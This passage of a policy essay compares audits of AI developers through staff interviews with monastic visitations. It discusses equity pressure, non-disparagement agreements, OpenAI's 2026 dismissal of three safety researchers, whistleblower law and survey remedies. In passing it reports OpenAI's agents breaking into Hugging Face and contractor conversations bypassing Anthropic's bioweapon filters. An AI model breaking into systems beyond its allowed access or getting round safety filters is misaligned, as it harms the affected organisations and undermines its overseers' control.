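| Ease of leaving | Very hard | Fairly easy, since rival developers are hiring |
| Duty to answer | On oath to a medieval bishop; today under canon law | None towards a private assessor, unless the employer imposes one |
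| Secrecy | In many orders, the visitor must keep what he learns secret | The employee must keep the company's secrets |
| Belief in the mission | Strong and widely shared | Often strong, but staff disagree about what it requires |
| Who can punish | His superior, who also controls his daily life | The employer, mainly by dismissal |

Staff are more likely to speak candidly if they are free to leave. A canon of Walsingham who accused Prior Lowth might have had to live under him for decades, but an AI researcher can go to a competitor. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported that OpenAI hired three people at once from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026. However, a rival developer may hesitate to hire someone who was dismissed for allegedly mishandling secrets.

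Many staff also worry about what their companies are building. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 people signed a petition asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Jasmine Wang, who worked on OpenAI's safety team at the time, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all staff at the leading developers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If that is right, a typical team of 40 would include three or four of them. They would presumably care a lot about getting a dangerous fault corrected. But employees who worry about risk may also keep quiet if they think their company is more careful than its rivals and fear that a damaging report would mainly help those rivals.

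Shares give staff a strong reason to keep quiet. Technology workers often accept lower starting salaries in return for shares, according to Business Insider. Employees usually earn these shares gradually over several years, a process called vesting, and normally forfeit any unvested shares if they lose their jobs. An engineer who has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks that speaking up carries a 5% risk of dismissal faces an expected loss of $100,000, excluding lost salary.

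A coming stock market listing adds to this pressure. OpenAI was cutting staff ahead of a listing in August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, and Calcalist put the company's potential value at $1 trillion. Anthropic was also preparing to list. If a scandal took 1% off the share price, an employee with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000, as would every colleague with the same holding. Speaking up would then cost the employee's friends money as well as embarrass them. This pressure probably eases once staff can sell their shares.

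Some monks risked prison or a lifetime of hostility. AI staff can leave an angry employer more easily, but some would give up a fortune by doing so, and monks had nothing like that at stake.

### Agreements not to criticise the company

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested shares, according to the passage Willison (2024) quotes. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

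Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign, although he had nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company wrote to former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to the CNBC report on NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that this freed most former employees and that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised.

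Weeks later Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign such agreements and keep them secret. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied that the company had never tied them to vested shares. He said it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

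McCandlish also said that some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that their agreement had explicitly forbidden this, and Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny that such agreements existed. Anthropic's terms were still much less coercive than OpenAI's. As another participant pointed out, someone who refused a severance agreement would usually have lost a few weeks' or months' extra pay.

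These agreements mainly restricted departing staff, and one commenter noted that OpenAI's current staff would not yet have signed theirs or even known about it. An auditor who interviewed only current staff might not have noticed any effect. The agreements harmed interviews with former staff, who otherwise have the least to fear from the company. Both companies have withdrawn the terms, except in some mutual agreements, but ordinary confidentiality obligations remain.

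### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in.

The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's investigators suspected the three of passing secrets about model design to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face inquiry, so Korbak had reason to talk to him. Security officers looked at the phones and found that some of the researchers' Signal chats with Greenblatt were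 set to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations, according to an NPR report published by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI told Wang the reason was her access to an executive's email.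 She said she had needed that access for earlier work and had asked the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI's research leaders responded that the three fired safety researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Their statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also said that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. It said that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

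Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details. OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier with Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it fired in 2024. He says the company told him that a memo he had sent the board about security was the reason he was fired rather than warned. According to *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers.

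The dismissals could discourage candour even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Staff know that three colleagues were dismissed over the handling of information, and that one of them had been assigned to work with the auditor, but they don't know exactly which actions led to the dismissals. In the earlier example, a member who weighed a harm of 100 against a benefit of 20 would speak at a 10% risk of retaliation if a correction was more likely than not. If the dismissals raised the risk to 20%, that member would stay silent even if a correction was certain.

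Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. In their open letter, quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the three researchers also warned that the dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at the company. Both accounts come from one side of the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. The three were also collaborating with outsiders over several months, which carries more risk of a leak than answering questions in an authorised interview. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever side is right.

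*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers.

### What whistleblower law protects

None of the main laws clearly protects an employee who answers a private auditor's questions.

| | California | European Union | US Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
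| Status | In force | In force; explicitly covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Pending |
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Whom they may tell | The attorney general, other authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | The organisation, national authorities and, in some situations, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and people "working for the employer" with power to investigate |
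| Answers to a private auditor | Not listed | Not a separate channel | Perhaps, if the auditor counts as working for the employer |

California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework. Any employee who reasonably believes this has happened can therefore report it to the attorney general with legal protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The statute, reproduced by FindLaw, does not list outside assessors among the recipients of protected reports, so the same employee has no such protection for telling METR. The employee could make a formal report first and talk to METR afterwards, but that is a much bigger step than answering an assessor's question.

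Adding auditors to the list would still leave some interviewees unprotected, because the statute covers only employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation or a serious danger. An auditor also needs ordinary answers, such as "I never saw the test results", from people who don't know whether anything was wrong. The UN's rule for prison visits suits interviews better because it forbids punishing people for any information they give, true or false.

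The California law's burden of proof would matter in a dispute like OpenAI's. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. If talking to an approved assessor counted as a protected disclosure, a company could not rely in court on a general statement about a breach of trust.

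Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter. The updates should help convince staff that speaking up changes something. However, the Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often work out who made a report, and the law does not explicitly stop them from trying. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". A lawsuit by the employee would probably worry a company more. The law does not protect contractors, so it would not have covered the tens of thousands of contractors whose conversations bypassed Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

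In the European Union, the general Whistleblowing Directive protects a wider range of people, as Koivula and Koch explain in their guide. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* also lets people anonymously report breaches of the AI Act and answer officials' follow-up questions. This is close to a private interview, except that the employee has to start it. A company can break its own policy without breaching the Act, and the Directive may then be of little use.

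The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover contractors, award double back pay and stop employers from using contracts to avoid it. A court might decide that an auditor hired by the company was "working for the employer". METR, which takes no payment from developers for its assessments, would fit that description less well, so the bill could protect staff conversations with the less independent auditor. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

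### Testing and using what staff say

An auditor can check an accusation more easily at an AI developer than a bishop could in a monastery. If an engineer says that a model was released without a required approval, there should be a timestamped record of the release, and the auditor can check whether an approval was recorded too. One witness may then be enough. The auditor can also cite the records in the report without mentioning the engineer, which a bishop could rarely do when the only evidence was what other monks had said.

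Developers decide how much time to allow for checking. Kokotajlo, who now runs a non-profit, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release and cut back its plans to fit, but it got four. According to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a standard that several evaluators have adopted states that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio was testing a product, but an auditor with four days would also struggle to question a team and check what its members said.

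Using the answers is harder still, because under the attestation rule Apollo needs either independent evidence or OpenAI's agreement before it can publish what an employee said. Personal ties between auditors and AI companies' staff may also worry witnesses. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI developers' staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, but an employee might still wonder who else would hear about the interview.

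### Who can order a correction

A bishop could issue injunctions on pain of excommunication, though people often disobeyed them, whereas a private assessor can only publish or persuade. Inside the company, the managers who can correct a fault may be responsible for it. In 2024, reports to Anthropic's anonymous line about breaches of its safety policy went by default to the executive in charge of that policy. Staff who did not trust that person could go to the board, where the designated contact was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. The employee who described the system offered to suggest adding another board member.

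Governments have more enforcement power than they did two years ago. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including failure to follow a published framework. The European Union began enforcing AI Act rules in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But officials can act on an assessor's finding only if they learn of it, and companies can redact reports. Each assessment agreement could let the assessor report any suspected breach of the law to regulators in confidence. Assessors would also need legal protection for doing so, since SB 53 gives them none.

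The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would also replace state safety laws with federal ones. If the Act removed California's penalties without creating equally strong ones, companies might face more reviews but less pressure to correct what the reviewers found.

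### Remedies

Interviewing everyone in a unit is the remedy closest to monastic practice, and it helps hide who revealed something. Korbak was in nearly the opposite position, since everyone at OpenAI who followed the inquiry could know that he dealt with METR. No experiment has compared interviewing a whole unit with interviewing a few people, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and the monastic records. Interviewing everyone also does not hide the source when only one person could have known the secret. The Anthropic employee who described the reporting line conceded that the company could do little about this beyond promising not to retaliate.

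Garbled surveys are better for finding out which faults are widespread. Suppose that 90 people in a company of 3,000 have seen a model released without a required approval. If a computer chooses exactly one in five answers beforehand to record as "yes", and everyone answers truthfully, it will record 672 yeses, give or take four. The auditor can then estimate that 3% of staff have seen the breach, with a typical error of less than 0.2 percentage points. If the list of recorded answers leaked, there would be only a 13% chance that a person recorded as "yes" had given that answer.

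The Bangladesh experiment gives good reason to expect more honest answers this way. But if 1% of staff misunderstood the question, they would add about 24 false yeses, which would hide a breach that only four people knew about. Staff would also have to trust the software, so an outsider should run the survey on devices the company does not control.

Having a third party choose and pay the auditor addresses a different weakness, the auditor's dependence on the company. In Gujarat, this and repeat measurements together made auditors much more honest. It would not directly help a frightened engineer, but an auditor who did not need the company's goodwill could insist on private access to everyone. The equivalent of a repeat measurement would be for a second assessor to re-interview a random fifth of the same people. Only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, so there would be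 few assessors to choose from at first.

Bans on reprisals have a discouraging record, as the treatment of some European prisoners showed. A ban at an AI developer would work better with someone to enforce it. The assessment contract could require the company to show its evidence to an outside arbiter before dismissing anyone the assessor had interviewed in the past year. OpenAI said it generally keeps individual employment matters private, which is reasonable, but an arbiter could have read the investigation file in confidence and said publicly whether contact with METR had played any part in the dismissals.

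Leavers no longer have a job to lose, and they have already given up their unvested shares. An assessor could routinely interview every leaver, so that accepting would not single anyone out. The company would have to waive its confidentiality terms for these conversations. Some leavers will have a grudge, many will still own shares, and none can describe what happened after they left. They are most useful for telling the assessor which records to ask for. Monks had little chance to speak in this way, though two canons of Cartmel took their complaints to London after the visitor had left.

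For a first attempt, interviews with whole teams and with everyone who leaves seem best, backed by a contractual ban on reprisals with an arbiter. These interviews could begin without new legislation. A garbled survey could come first to show which commitments deserve attention.

### Cost, secrets and trust

One possible objection to these audits is their cost. If every employee gave an assessor one hour a year, the company would lose about 0.05% of its staff's working time. Checking what people said, and delaying any release that had to wait for the result, would cost more. A company could limit these costs by auditing only a few randomly chosen commitments each year.

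The risk to trade secrets is more serious. During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. But most questions about conduct don't involve technical secrets. For example, an assessor can ask who approved a release without learning how the model works.

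Sometimes, however, the confidential information is itself the safety concern. The three dismissed researchers had been warning colleagues about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand, and model architecture is one of the subjects that Anthropic's staff may not discuss with METR. Anthropic could give one or two assessors full access on condition that they work for no other developer for a fixed period. This would reduce the risk of a leak to competitors but not remove it.

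The last objection is that interviews would make colleagues suspicious of one another. People might speak less freely in meetings if they thought someone would repeat their remarks to an auditor. This could do damage in research teams, which depend heavily on shared norms. The damage would be worst if the auditor interviewed only a few people after a complaint. Routine interviews with everyone are less alarming, and in the survey of Catholic communities, visits that leaders found strengthening were associated with less misconduct. The auditor can also begin by asking each person what makes the policy hard to follow, a question they can answer without accusing anyone. Leak investigations that end with security officers looking through personal phones presumably damage trust too.
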